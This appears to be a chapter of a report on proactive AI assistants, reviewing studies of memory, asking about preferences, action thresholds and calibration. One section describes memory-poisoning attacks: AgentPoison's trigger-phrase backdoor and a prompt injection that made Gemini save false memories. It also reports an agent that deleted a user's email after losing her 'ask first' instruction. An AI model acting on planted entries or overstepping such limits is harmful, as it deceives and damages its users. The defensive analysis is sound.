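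These rules are advice to the model. It is instructed to treat the memory as a reference and is allowed to act even when the wording of a cue or the phase doesn't match the scene. A rule to bring milk during preparation therefore doesn't forbid bringing it later. Forbidding that takes a standing rule, meaning a limit set in advance, that is enforced somewhere else.

At the end of the day, Qwen3.5-27B runs again, this time with step-by-step reasoning switched on. It receives 200 frames from the day's recording, the current memory, a summary of what the person and the robot did, and any comments from the user. It lists everything the person moved by hand, works out how the robot could have moved those things instead, and rewrites the rules accordingly. This takes about a minute.

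The cues can be indirect. In one rule the model wrote, the robot puts the cereal bag away when the person reaches for the milk, since that suggests they have finished with the cereal. The cue cannot be "the person is handling the cereal bag" because the robot must not touch an object that the person is holding.

Lee and colleagues tested the system on recordings of one user having the same breakfast on five days. The robot had six possible tasks: bringing the cereal, bringing the milk, putting away the cereal, the milk and the empty bowl, and throwing away a used wet wipe. The researchers labelled 1,146 frames, one per second, with the task that was due or "no action". For comparison, they ran the same model without a memory and with a memory that held a flat list of rules and no phases.

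The table gives the F1 score averaged over the six tasks. It also gives the share of quiet frames, where no help was due, in which the system would have acted.

| Day | F1, memory with phases | F1, flat list of rules | F1, no memory | False alarms in quiet frames, memory with phases | False alarms in quiet frames, no memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 21% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 38% | 32% | 19% | 17% | 9% |
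| 3 | 48% | 40% | 34% | 28% | 10% |
| 4 | 56% | 33% | 30% | 27% | 13% |
| 5 | 59% | 37% | 25% | 26% | 15% |

Much of the improvement came from the milk task. Without a memory, the model recognised at most 1% of the frames in which milk was due, because pouring cereal doesn't show that this person takes milk with it. After one night's reflection, the system with phases recognised 87% of them. Memory made almost no difference to the used wipe (an F1 of 69% against 68% on the last day), which anyone would recognise as rubbish. Two older methods, one that tracks progress through a fixed plan and one that reacts to changes in the scene, hardly ever proposed any of the tasks.

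The system also became quicker to propose a task once it was due, with the delay dropping from about five seconds on the first day to about one second by the fifth.

More help came with more false alarms. By the fifth day, the system with phases would have acted in about 31 of the 118 quiet seconds, compared with 18 without a memory. Some of these seconds were consecutive, so the person would have noticed fewer than 31 separate interruptions. Lee and colleagues found that the system sometimes acted when the user briefly handled an object without meaning to use it. They think the right response in such cases is often to ask, which their system can't do.

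All this evidence comes from one person and roughly 20 minutes of video, in which some task was due 41% of the time. A second routine, with vitamins, water and a can of Coke, showed a similar pattern, but help came more slowly, with the delay falling from about 17 seconds to 10. The recordings also did not include the user's reaction to being helped.

Moving real objects was harder still. In separate trials, the arm completed 41 of 60 attempts, compared with 23 for a single model that had to both choose the tasks and move the arm. The arm delivered the milk in only 3 of 10 attempts, so it would usually have failed to deliver it even after a correct guess about the milk.

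### When the routine changes

The researchers then measured how much harm an outdated habit can do by applying the memory from five days of the cereal routine to the vitamin routine. On the first day, the system recognised fewer needs than the same model without memory, because it had learned to expect that a person who sits down with a bowl wants cereal, when this person wanted vitamins.

One night's reflection repaired most of the damage. From the second day on, the old memory performed about as well as one built from scratch for the new routine. With reflection switched off and the old memory left unchanged, the system performed worse than the memory-free model on all five days. When the routine changed in the opposite direction, from vitamins to cereal, recovery took until the third day.

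The test used a favourable kind of change, in which everything changed at once and stayed changed. If Ana skips breakfast on Tuesdays, or a friend stays for the weekend, the reflecting model has to infer from one recording whether the habit has changed or the day was unusual. Its instructions are to keep any rule whose cue did not occur that day, which preserves the cereal rule during the friend's visit but also long after Ana has given up cereal. Because the memory is not updated until evening, the robot can repeat a mistake all day.

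### When doing it yourself counts as wanting help

The nightly instructions make a questionable assumption about people. Suppose the memory has a rule for putting the cereal away, but the recording shows that the person did it. The instructions for the flat-list version explain that the task was most likely still wanted and that the robot missed its chance because the cue was too strict. In both versions, the reflecting model must then add another cue to the rule so that the robot acts on more occasions.

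Lee and colleagues give an example in which the user put the cereal bag straight into storage without first setting it on the desk. The model inferred that the existing cues had come too late and added "finishes pouring cereal" as an earlier one. That inference may have been right, but the recording would look the same if the user preferred to put the bag away themselves. In that case, each morning they did so would make the robot step in earlier.

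This is close to treating silence as consent, because the person has neither asked for help nor refused it, yet the system takes their behaviour as a reason to help more. The instructions show the same bias elsewhere, telling the model to err on the side of "MORE rules, not fewer" and to remove a rule only when it is clearly wrong.

After the user fetched the milk without help, the reflecting model in the flat-list version added "holds the bowl" to the cues for bringing milk. The system then repeatedly proposed bringing milk while the user was eating, although they had already poured it. The version with phases did not do this, because its eating phase contained no rule about milk.

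It is hard to tell how much of the overall rise in false alarms comes from this one instruction, since the nightly rewrite also added useful rules. But a memory frozen after the first day produced fewer false alarms than one the system rewrote every night. A comment from the user would override all of this, because the instructions give human feedback priority over the model's own judgement. So a user who wants less help has to say so, and the system may offer more if they stay silent.

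### Asking today for something needed next month

Watching people's behaviour reveals only the preferences they happen to act on. *Ask Now, Use Later* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) studies asking them instead. In its example, a user avoids crowded or loud events but has never mentioned it, and an assistant handling invitations while the user is offline accepts the wrong one. The assistant could have asked weeks earlier, during a related task, even though that task didn't require the answer.

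Wu and colleagues express the value of a way of asking, $\pi$, as

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mathcal{D}_u}\left[U(\tau; I^*, \pi)\right] - C(\pi)$$

Here $\tau$ is a future task, $\mathcal{D}_u$ the range of tasks this user is likely to bring, $I^*$ the user's actual preferences, $U$ how well the assistant serves those preferences, and $C$ the burden of questions on the user. If the assistant asks Ana today whether the shop may send substitutes, the question bothers her now, but her answer helps only if something is out of stock later, which the assistant can't know in advance.

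To measure this, the researchers invented 20 users with 284 hidden preferences between them, about 14 each. An agent first did about 28 everyday tasks for each user and could ask questions as it worked. A language model played the user and did not volunteer the preferences. Then the user went offline, and the agent had to do one task for each preference, using only the record of the earlier conversations. A program checked whether the agent's first relevant decision respected the preference, since an absent user can't correct a bad one.

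The researchers tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. Without special instructions, the models handled 15.0% to 23.7% of the later tasks correctly. When told the relevant preference, they handled 82.5% to 96.7% correctly. The low starting scores are partly deliberate, because the researchers kept only preferences that a sensible agent would violate if it did not know them.

Encouraging the models to ask, with instructions explaining which kinds of preference are worth asking about, helped surprisingly little. Six of the eight still asked at most about one such question per seven tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained the most, rising from 20.1% to 32.0%.

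The researchers also told the models to ask one question in every task, and seven of the eight roughly complied. Only 6% to 10% of those seven models' questions matched a hidden preference. GPT-5.4 asked each user about 28 questions and learned fewer than two of their 14 preferences. When the seven models did learn a preference this way, they applied it in 70% to 87% of cases, so the main difficulty was knowing what to ask.

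The scoring was somewhat harsh. A question about a lasting preference outside the user's list counted as a miss, though it could have been useful to a real person. For 28% of the preferences, none of the everyday tasks involved the same kind of action, so the agent had little reason to think of the subject. The users were also synthetic, and their preferences never changed or conflicted. Even so, the gap of 62 to 77 percentage points is too large for these limitations to fully explain.

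### Preparing while nobody is there

An assistant can also use its memory to work ahead. Hu and colleagues built ProAct, which predicts during idle time what the user will want next and gathers material for it. After someone schedules a project review, for instance, it may predict a need for slides and collect progress notes and known risks. The system scores each predicted need $z$ as

$$S(z) = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(r_z + g_z + v_z + \tau_z\right)$$

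The score is the average of four parts, each from 0 to 100: relevance to the user ($r_z$), how much information is missing ($g_z$), how much the work would add to what is already in memory ($v_z$), and timeliness ($\tau_z$). ProAct starts work immediately only on needs that score at least 60. The slides score 95, 80, 90 and 95, which average 90. A need with three perfect scores and zero for timeliness would still pass with 75. That is tolerable for work that stays in the background, and ProAct decides separately whether to show the result at once, hold it for a later reply, or store it silently.

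The researchers tested ProAct on ProActEval, a set of 200 invented scenarios in which some needs follow predictably from others. Someone who learns that their employer matches pension contributions, for example, will probably ask how to enrol. A simulated user works through a list of needs and skips any that the assistant has already covered.

ProAct met all the essential needs in an average of 6.9 turns of conversation, compared with 8.1 for the same system without any preparation. The share of unsupported claims fell from 13.2% to 9.5%. Searching in idle time without predicting anything first reduced the average only to 8.0 turns, so most of the reduction came from the predictions.

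ProAct used about 112,000 extra tokens (the pieces of text that a language model processes) per scenario, or roughly 93,000 for each turn it saved. It anticipated 43% of the predictable needs. In a smaller test, allowing more searches raised that share without steadily reducing the number of turns. An adapted version of ProactiveAgent, an earlier system, anticipated only 32 of 1,572 needs and still finished in 7.1 turns, so anticipation can't be the only reason conversations get shorter.

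ProActEval is also a best case, because the researchers wrote the predictable links into the scenarios and a language model judged the results. Hu and colleagues warn that preparation can backfire when it competes with the answer to the user's question.

ProAct also saves the material it prepares during idle time and uses it in later predictions, so part of its memory store consists of the assistant's own guesses about what the user might want. It attaches a record of the supporting evidence to each item, which at least makes it possible to separate these guesses from what the user said.

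### Lost instructions, mixed-up people and planted entries

When a conversation grows too long for the model's context, the harness usually replaces the older part with a summary. The summary may keep the task but drop a condition attached to it. This happened to a user of OpenClaw, whose agent lost her instruction to ask first and began deleting her email. One incident doesn't show how often this happens, but it is a good reason to keep important limits in the harness, where no summary can remove them.

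A model may not use what it has learned even when it keeps the full record. Wu and colleagues never summarised the conversations. Four of their models asked at least some good questions without being forced to, which makes them useful for comparison. These models applied 78% to 100% of the preferences they had learned, but only 70% to 87% when they had to ask a question in every task. The extra questions may have made the useful answers harder to find, though the researchers ran each test only once and present this as an observation.

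A memory that is accurate about one person can also be wrong about another. The rules in the KAIST robot's memory refer only to "Person", as in "Person sits down at the desk", without a name. That was fine for a desk with one user. In Ana's kitchen, if Ben sat down with a bowl, the assistant would give him Ana's cereal. If he put it back himself, the nightly reflection could widen Ana's rule based on his behaviour. Neither Lee and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues could have observed this, since one study had a single user and the other gave every simulated user a separate history. An assistant in a shared environment needs to record whose preference it has learned and recognise who is in front of it.

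Attackers can also use prompt injection to plant false entries in an assistant's memory, which security researchers call memory poisoning. The entries may not take effect until weeks later. In *AgentPoison* (2024), Zhaorun Chen and colleagues planted malicious records in the memories of three kinds of agent, including one that handled medical records. The planted records made up less than 0.1% of the memory and affected the agent only when a request contained a particular phrase. The attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time on average, while performance on ordinary requests fell by 1% or less, so a user checking the assistant's general performance would have found nothing wrong.

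Chen and colleagues assumed that the attacker could write to the memory. A proactive assistant that takes notes on incoming mail gives a limited form of that access to anyone with the user's address. In 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed how an outsider might use it against Google's Gemini. He asked Gemini to summarise a document in which he had hidden instructions to save false facts about him, including that he was 102 years old, once he typed a word such as "yes". When he later typed the word for another reason, Gemini treated it as permission and saved the false facts. Gemini displays a notice when it saves a memory, so an attentive user could have caught the false entry.

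### What users can see, correct and delete

ChatGPT's users can open a summary of what it remembers, correct it, and add instructions about which topics it should bring up. OpenAI cautions that the summary may not include every detail ChatGPT could use. Users therefore can't rule out errors in ChatGPT's memory by checking the summary.

To remove a fact for good, the user has to delete its source as well, because the same fact may exist in several forms. If Ana removes "avoids walnuts" from her profile, Monday's conversation still contains the sentence it came from, and the next round of reflection could write the entry again. Similarly, according to OpenAI's help page, turning memory off leaves past chats in place, and ChatGPT may create new memories from them if the user turns it on again.

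Users of dots had much less control at launch. They could not view or edit individual memories, according to Search Engine Journal's report on OpenAI's help pages at the end of September 2026. Disconnecting an app stopped the dot from reading new content in it but did not erase what the dot had already saved. The only complete remedy was to reset the dot, which deleted all its conversations, memories and scheduled tasks. Dots also look for useful information without being asked and save private notes on what they find, so some of what users couldn't inspect came from work they had not requested.

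These restrictions may have changed since September, though the controls OpenAI added in December were for running tasks. Until OpenAI documents a way to edit individual memories, a user who disconnects a mailbox should assume that the dot still has its notes on the mail.

Users of Meta's Muse can tell it to "forget" specific things it has learned, which is more precise than a full reset. But Ana can only ask Muse to forget what she knows it has stored, and Muse's record of its actions does not list what it has learned. Meta also does not say in its announcement how far forgetting extends. If Muse has used Ben's allergy to plan a month of menus, the menus may remain after the allergy is forgotten, and so may any conclusions Muse drew from them. Ben has no "forget" command, even though the entry is about his health.

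Linking stored information to its sources would make deletion more thorough. Park and colleagues' characters stored each conclusion with links to the memories behind it, and ProAct does something similar with its prepared material. A system built this way could use the links to find everything that depends on a deleted fact, then remove or recheck those entries.

The form of the memory matters just as much to someone who wants to correct it. The KAIST robot's rules for a whole breakfast fit on about a page of plain English. Anyone could read that page, find "holds the bowl" among the cues for bringing milk, and cross it out without knowing anything about how the model works.

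## Deciding whether to act, ask or do nothing

By Thursday morning, Ana's assistant has used perception and memory to guess that she probably wants the lasagne ingredients ordered. It now has to decide whether to order them, ask her or do nothing. Horvitz set out a rule for this decision in 1999, and newer systems still build on it. For each option, the assistant estimates how good the result would be if Ana wants the help and how good it would be if she doesn't. It multiplies each estimate by the probability of that case and adds the results to get the option's expected utility. It then picks the option with the highest expected utility.

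### Two thresholds

Let $p$ be the probability that Ana wants the order. The utilities here are invented:

| Option | If Ana wants the order | If she does not |
|---|---|---|
| Act: place the order | 1 | −3 |
| Ask: "Shall I order this?" | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

A correct order is worth most because Ana gets the food without having to do anything. A question gets her the same food but takes a moment of her attention. If she doesn't want the food, the question is a small nuisance, but after an order she has to cancel the delivery or eat a second lasagne. Only the differences between options affect the choice, so the scale measures everything relative to doing nothing. Doing nothing therefore scores zero even when Ana wants the food, and the harm of a missed need is counted as the 1 she failed to gain.

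The expected utilities are

$$
\begin{aligned}
EU(\text{act}) &= 1 \cdot p - 3(1-p) = 4p - 3 \\
EU(\text{ask}) &= 0.7p - 0.2(1-p) = 0.9p - 0.2 \\
EU(\text{nothing}) &= 0
\end{aligned}
$$

Asking is better than doing nothing when $0.9p > 0.2$, and acting is better than asking when $4p - 3 > 0.9p - 0.2$. The assistant should therefore do nothing when $p$ is below 0.22, ask when it is between 0.22 and 0.90, and act when it is above 0.90. If it could not ask, it should act from 0.75 upwards, so being able to ask raises the threshold for acting.

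The upper threshold depends on only two quantities. Asking first avoids a harm of 2.8 when Ana doesn't want the order (−0.2 instead of −3), and it sacrifices 0.3 of convenience when she does (0.7 instead of 1):

$$p^{*} = \frac{2.8}{2.8 + 0.3} \approx 0.90$$

Now suppose that Ben pays half of every grocery bill and has already bought the food. An unwanted order wastes his money and takes up fridge space, so the total harm rises from 3 to 10. The upper threshold becomes $9.8 / (9.8 + 0.3)$, or 0.97. The lower threshold stays at 0.22 because asking Ana a question does not harm Ben.

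| $p$ | Act, if an unwanted order costs 3 | Act, if it costs 10 | Ask | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −2.60 | −8.90 | −0.11 | Do nothing |
| 0.50 | −1.00 | −4.50 | 0.25 | Ask |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | −1.20 | 0.52 | Ask |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.66 | Act at a cost of 3, ask at a cost of 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.69 | Act |

The formula does not automatically account for Ben. Horvitz wrote it for one person reading her own email, and an assistant that calculates correctly but uses only Ana's costs will order at 0.95.

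The utilities also change with the situation. In Horvitz's examples, an unwanted action is worse when the user is concentrating hard on something else, and inaction is worse when the user is in a hurry. If Ana has no time to shop, and missing her need is therefore one unit worse, asking becomes worthwhile from $p = 0.11$. The threshold for acting stays at 0.90, since a question would also get her the food. It falls only when a question might not work, for example if Ana is in a meeting and may not answer before the delivery slot closes. Asking might then be worth 0.2 instead of 0.7 when she wants the order, so the assistant should do nothing up to 0.50, ask between 0.50 and 0.78, and act from 0.78.

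The comparison should cover only actions the assistant is allowed to take. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey that extends Horvitz's rule to language-model agents, treats permission as a hard limit, because a large enough expected benefit could always outweigh a penalty for acting without permission. After ten accepted baskets, the assistant may have a higher estimate of $p$, but it still needs permission to order the eleventh.

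### Doing nothing for now

Horvitz's calculation compares the options at a single moment. But an assistant that stays silent on Thursday morning can reconsider that afternoon, and Tang, Cao and colleagues include the value of that later chance when they calculate the value of staying silent.

Suppose $p$ is 0.5 in the morning, and a shared shopping list will show by evening whether Ben has bought the food. Asking now is worth 0.25. Waiting is worth 0.5, because the assistant will place a correct order half the time and no order the other half. But delivery slots sell out. If the chance of still finding one in the evening is $s$, waiting is worth $0.5s$ and beats asking only when $s$ is above 0.5.

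Tang, Cao and colleagues conclude that a fixed threshold on the probability of need, $p$, is not generally the best policy. Two moments with the same $p$ can call for different choices if better information will soon arrive in one case but not the other, or if the assistant has good help ready in one and poor help in the other.

### Why 0.95 has to mean 0.95

The thresholds work only if the model's probabilities are calibrated. For example, the user should want the help in 95% of the cases to which the model assigns a probability of 0.95.

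Suppose the model outputs 0.95 when the true probability is 0.7. With the original costs, the assistant orders because 0.95 is above the 0.90 threshold. It calculates an expected utility of 0.80 per order, but the true value is $4 \times 0.7 - 3 = -0.2$. Asking would have been worth 0.43, and doing nothing would also have been better than ordering. Over 100 such orders, Ana gets 30 unwanted deliveries instead of the five that the model's figure implies. With Ben's costs included, 0.95 is below the 0.97 threshold, so the assistant happens to ask. If the model outputs 0.98 for the same cases, the assistant orders, and each order has an expected utility of −2.3.

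Errors in this direction seem likely. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, notes that developers who use a commercial model often can't see its internal probabilities, and that sampling many answers at every step is too slow. The practical option is to have the model state its own confidence, but agents tend to overstate it. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found that six open-weight models assigned up to 26% more confidence to their own answers than to identical answers that appeared to come from a user. Relabelling the model's answer as the user's before requesting a confidence figure reduced this gap without retraining. The finding seems relevant to a proactive assistant because the idea that Ana needs groceries comes entirely from the assistant.

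A uniform correction may not be enough. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found the most overconfidence on hard tests and substantial underconfidence on easy ones. Subtracting a fixed amount from every estimate would therefore make the easy cases worse. These experiments also used questions with known answers, and it is harder to establish whether Ana wanted help on Thursday. If she orders groceries once a week, collecting a hundred cases takes almost two years. Even then, 95% and 90% differ by only five unwanted orders (five versus ten), which could easily be chance. Developers can pool data from many users, but the result describes an average user.

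### PRISM: needing help and accepting it

Ana may need help and still reject it, for instance because she prefers to choose the cheese herself. She may also accept something she didn't need. Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, estimate these two things separately. Their system uses $p_{\text{need}}$, the probability that the user needs help, and $p_{\text{accept}}$, the probability that she would accept an offer if it came. It makes the offer when

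$$p_{\text{accept}} \ge \frac{C_{FA}}{C_{FA} + p_{\text{need}}\, C_{FN}}$$

where $C_{FA}$ is the cost of a false alarm and $C_{FN}$ the cost of a missed need. The formula comes from comparing two expected costs. An offer costs $C_{FA}$ if the user rejects it, so its expected cost is $(1 - p_{\text{accept}})\,C_{FA}$. Silence costs $C_{FN}$ if she needed the help and would have accepted it, which gives $p_{\text{accept}}\, p_{\text{need}}\, C_{FN}$. If a missed need costs twice as much as a false alarm, a $p_{\text{need}}$ of 0.9 puts the threshold at 0.36, and a $p_{\text{need}}$ of 0.2 puts it at 0.71.

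A fast pass produces both estimates. If $p_{\text{accept}}$ is within 0.1 of the threshold, the model makes one longer reasoning pass before deciding. In the first example, that would happen for any estimate between 0.26 and 0.46. Sending about 11% of cases to the longer pass raised the F1 score from 83.1% to 88.2% and the 95th-percentile response time only from 176 to 196 milliseconds. Reasoning at length about every case took 312 milliseconds and scored lower, at 86.8%. The selective method's advantage is uncertain, however, because Fu and colleagues report its precision as 78.8% in one table and 73.1% in another, for the same cost setting and margin. At 73.1%, it would do worse than reasoning at length about every case.

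The main test used 233 short sequences of computer and everyday activity from a benchmark called ProactiveBench. A majority vote of three language models determined whether each offer was rated as needed and acceptable. These ratings matched those of seven human volunteers on 89% of 229 sampled events.

The values in the results table's "False-Alarm" column equal 100% minus precision, so they give the share of offers that were unwanted, not the share of quiet moments at which the system interrupted. The last column of the table here is calculated from the published recall, precision and accuracy, assuming that all three cover the same events.

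| Model | Needs found | Offers that were unwanted | Events at which it made an offer (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 65% | 99% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98% | 55% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 52% | 95% |
| Qwen2-7B-Proactive, an earlier specialised model | 100% | 50% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1, which taught PRISM | 98% | 28% | 93% |
| Qwen3-8B before PRISM training | 74% | 27% | 61% |
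| Qwen3-8B with PRISM | 99% | 23% | 99% |

PRISM had the lowest share of unwanted offers. Human experts also rejected fewer offers from PRISM (26%) than from DeepSeek-R1 (30%). The commercial models in the comparison date from 2024, so PRISM's lead over them is weak evidence of how it compares with current products.

More surprisingly, the calculated column implies that PRISM made an offer at almost every event, although Fu and colleagues present it as a system that stays silent when help isn't needed. If so, its lead over GPT-4o would come mostly from offers that the judges liked better. In a separate test of different cost settings, the same calculation gives offers at about two thirds of events, so it is unclear from the paper how often PRISM stays silent.

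The controls do seem to work in the intended direction. When Fu and colleagues raised the penalty for a false alarm from 0.25 to 1.2 times the penalty for a missed need, precision rose from 70.4% to 76.8% and recall fell from 100% to 89.6%. This result matters because an appendix inverts the threshold formula, so that greater need makes an offer less likely. Under that formula, a higher penalty for false alarms would have produced more offers.

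With both probabilities, after calibration, 77% of offers were right, compared with 70% with $p_{\text{need}}$ alone and 46% with $p_{\text{accept}}$ alone. Fu and colleagues attribute the low result for $p_{\text{accept}}$ to people often accepting suggestions that come at a bad time.

PRISM also shows that poor calibration can make an elaborate rule do worse than a simple one. Before any special training, the formula with the moving threshold reached an F1 of 70.3%, compared with 80.7% for a plain cut-off at 0.5, because it relied more heavily on bad probabilities. For the trained model, Fu and colleagues used temperature scaling, which stretches or compresses all of a model's probabilities by one factor chosen on held-out data. This reduced the average gap between the estimated and actual frequency of need from 21.5 to 12.2 percentage points. An error of 12 points is still enough to move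 a case like Ana's order across the 0.90 threshold.

### PROBE: finding the problem and the right remedy

Even when a user wants help, an assistant may give the wrong kind. *Beyond Reactivity* (Pasternak, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2025) tested this with PROBE, a set of 1,000 invented office cases. Each case gives the model a description of a worker and about 80 emails, calendar entries and documents, which come to roughly 108,000 tokens. They contain a problem that nobody has pointed out, such as a missed deadline. The model has to search for the relevant documents, identify the problem, and resolve it by choosing one of about 25 actions and filling in the details.

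| Model | Search (F1) | Identify | Resolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.19 |

In the search stage, GPT-5 found 59% of the relevant documents, and 73% of the documents it selected were relevant. The other models found less than half of them. Three agent frameworks that had to use search tools to find documents had much lower search scores, from 0.12 to 0.25, even though they ran on GPT-5-mini, which performed about as well as GPT-5 when it received all the documents at once. A search tool needs a query, which is hard to write when the assistant doesn't yet know what is wrong.

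A model could get half credit for identifying a problem if it had the essentials right but some minor details wrong. Among the five models that Pasternak and colleagues analysed, the most common error was a wrong cause, found in 65% to 85% of failures. Models also blamed or named the wrong person in 47% to 78% of failures. In a shared environment, an assistant that makes this mistake could remind a colleague to do work they have already done. GPT-4.1-mini identified problems as well as GPT-5 did but found few of the documents, so it was probably guessing from the description of the worker. Its guesses were of limited use at the next stage, where its score fell to half of GPT-5's.

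When a model identified the problem but failed to resolve it, it had usually chosen the right kind of action, such as sending a reminder, but left out a critical detail or got one wrong. Only about 10% of these failures involved the wrong kind of action.

Half credit was available here too, so the best score of 0.40 doesn't mean that models solved 40% of cases. A score of 1.0 isn't a realistic target. Three people with degrees in mathematics or computer science tried 25 cases each and averaged 0.71 for identifying the problem and 0.67 for resolving it, even though their cases were shortened to about 1,000 tokens, with all the irrelevant documents removed. All the models date from 2025, and newer ones can probably handle long inputs better.

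PROBE also doesn't test whether an assistant can decide when to act, because every case contains a problem and doing nothing is always wrong. Pasternak and colleagues say that working out when to act remains unsolved. But the results show that a rule using only $p$ leaves out how often the assistant gets the action right. Suppose Ana certainly wants something done about Friday, and the assistant picks the right action with the right details six times in ten. If a wrong action does as much harm as an unwanted one, the probability to compare with the threshold is 0.6, and the assistant should show her the plan first. To act alone when $p$ is 0.95, it would have to get the action right 95% of the time.

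### Is there a measure of benefit to train on?

Developers could avoid setting thresholds by hand if they could train an assistant with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out choices and a score, called the reward, reinforces the better ones. The reward for proactive help would have to measure whether the help left the person better off. *When Should the Agent Speak?* (An, 2026), a survey of intervention timing, argues that no such shared and validated reward exists for general-purpose assistants. The survey contrasts these assistants with health apps, which can randomise whether to intervene and then measure a specific outcome soon afterwards.

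In the toothbrushing trial reported in *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (2026), a system decided at random, at 4 am and 4 pm each day, whether to send a prompt, and recorded when people brushed. Comparing the periods with and without prompts shows whether prompts make a difference. A good outcome measure is evidently not enough, though, because the prompts were still poorly timed. The trial randomised whether to send a prompt but fixed the time, so when people brushed after a prompt, they did so about two hours later on average.

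Several systems for open-ended help do have something to train or test against, so An's claim needs checking against them:

- *When2Speak* (2026) trained a model for group conversations with a reward whose costs the designers chose. Missed interventions fell from 52% to about 20%, and false interruptions rose from 4% to between 20% and 23%. Different costs would have led to a different balance, and nothing in the training showed which balance people would prefer.
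- *ProActor* uses windows of opportunity that an automated process has marked in conversations, so its reward is only as good as those marks.
- *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) collected people's opinions on when an agent should contribute to a group chat, including the earliest and latest acceptable moments. Models tended to speak too early by this standard.
- *FLUID* (2026) comes closest to a counterexample. Its timing score declines gradually for interventions that come at less suitable moments, and its authors fitted the shape of that decline to human ratings.
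- Andrist and colleagues measure benefit more directly, as time saved, but for people following known instructions. They count premature interventions separately, without saying how many saved seconds would make up for one of them.

FLUID has a validated measure, at least for timing, but it was validated by agreement with raters. Raters can approve of a remark's timing even if the remark does nothing for the person who hears it. Time saved is a real benefit, but it has no obvious equivalent for a reminder about a friend's birthday. An claims only that open-ended assistance has no shared reward tied to benefit, and all five examples are consistent with that. An proposes a benchmark with an explicit penalty for interruptions and has tried its scoring on 131.5 hours of labelled material. The trial showed that the scores can distinguish between policies, which is necessary but doesn't establish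 that the higher-scoring policy is better for people.

Ordinary use won't supply the missing data. Tang, Cao and colleagues point out that an assistant can record Ana's reaction when it offers help, but not whether she needed help when it stayed silent. Training on acceptances would therefore teach it to make offers when people readily say yes. Randomising when it offers help would fix this, as in the toothbrushing trial, but the assistant would then sometimes withhold help that seems useful and offer help that doesn't. That is acceptable for shopping suggestions, but much less so for warnings about a hot pan.

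### Nobody knows their own utilities

If the benefit hasn't been measured, someone has to supply the utilities, and Ana can't say whether an unwanted order is worth −3 or −10 to her. She has never rated groceries this way, and her answer would depend on the day. Horvitz anticipated part of this difficulty by letting LookOut's users change its default utilities, or skip them and set the two thresholds directly. "Ask me unless you're 90% sure" is easier to understand than a utility of −3, but Ana would still have to know how much trouble the remaining 10% would cause.

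The exact numbers often matter less than the objection suggests. If an unwanted order costs between 3 and 20, the threshold for acting stays between 0.90 and 0.99, so at $p = 0.6$ the assistant should ask in every case. The numbers matter when $p$ is high, because they determine whether Ana tolerates one wrong order in ten or one in seventy. Poor calibration also does the most damage in this range.

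One reply to the objection is to learn the utilities from people's behaviour. LookOut did this for timing. It recorded how long users read a message before opening the calendar, and learned to wait longer before offering help with a long email. This worked because the behaviour closely matched the quantity LookOut had to estimate. The downsides of an action are harder to observe. Keeping an unwanted delivery can look like approval, and a record of Ana's clicks does not capture the downsides for Ben.

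Developers can also start from cautious defaults, with a high penalty for anything that is hard to undo. This requires no information from Ana, but too much caution can make the assistant miss needs. In one of PRISM's tests, an untrained model using a threshold derived from fixed penalties found only 39% of needs. Fu and colleagues also warn that the appropriate penalties change, because missing a need becomes more harmful as a deadline approaches and a false alarm becomes less harmful when someone is visibly stuck.

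The remaining option is to ask Ana what she wants instead of guessing. A small signal may be enough to do this. *Jarvis* (2026) studied a speech agent for group discussions. Participants rated the agent as less intrusive when it first raised a virtual hand and waited for permission to speak, with the average rating for "not intrusive" rising from 3.57 to 4.70. However, the hand-raising session always came after the session without it, so participants may have just got used to the agent.

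An assistant also has to distinguish doubt about its next action from doubt about whether it has enough information. Matsnev had agents rate separately their confidence in the next action and how incomplete the user's request was, and ask a question only when the request was rated highly incomplete. For example, an agent choosing among many similar shirts should take care, but one that doesn't know the size should ask. In simulated household tasks, half of which lacked necessary details, using two ratings instead of a single confidence rating raised the F1 score for asking at the right times by 73% on average across five models. A proactive assistant has no request to check for gaps, so it would have to apply the same idea to its own guess about what Ana wants. Tang, Cao and colleagues add that a question has no value as information unless some possible answer would change what the assistant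 does next.

Questions that each seem worth asking can bring no overall benefit if there are too many of them. In the earlier example of rare needs, only 8 of the assistant's 28 daily guesses were right, so $p$ is about 0.29, just above the threshold for asking. If the assistant asks every time, Ana gains 8 × 0.7 = 5.6 and loses 20 × 0.2 = 4, so she ends the day slightly better off. But if pointless questions annoy her more as the day goes on, and the average loss rises from 0.2 to 0.28, she loses 5.6 in total, which cancels the gain.

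## How unasked help affects the user

Once Ana's assistant has decided to help with the shopping, it has to choose when to tell her, whether to present a finished basket or ask her a question, and how noticeable to be. Telling her at once may interrupt a phone call, but the delivery slot may be gone if it waits. A finished basket saves her the most work, while a question such as "Are you still cooking on Friday?" takes more thought but leaves the plan to her. She will probably notice a pop-up, but may not read a line in a sidebar for hours.

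These choices also affect oversight. Ana can correct only the help she notices, and only while she keeps using the assistant and looking at what it does.

### Help the user does not know about

If the assistant orders milk without telling Ana, she also buys milk on her way home. The flat ends up with twice as much milk as it needs, even though the assistant read the fridge correctly and made a reasonable decision.

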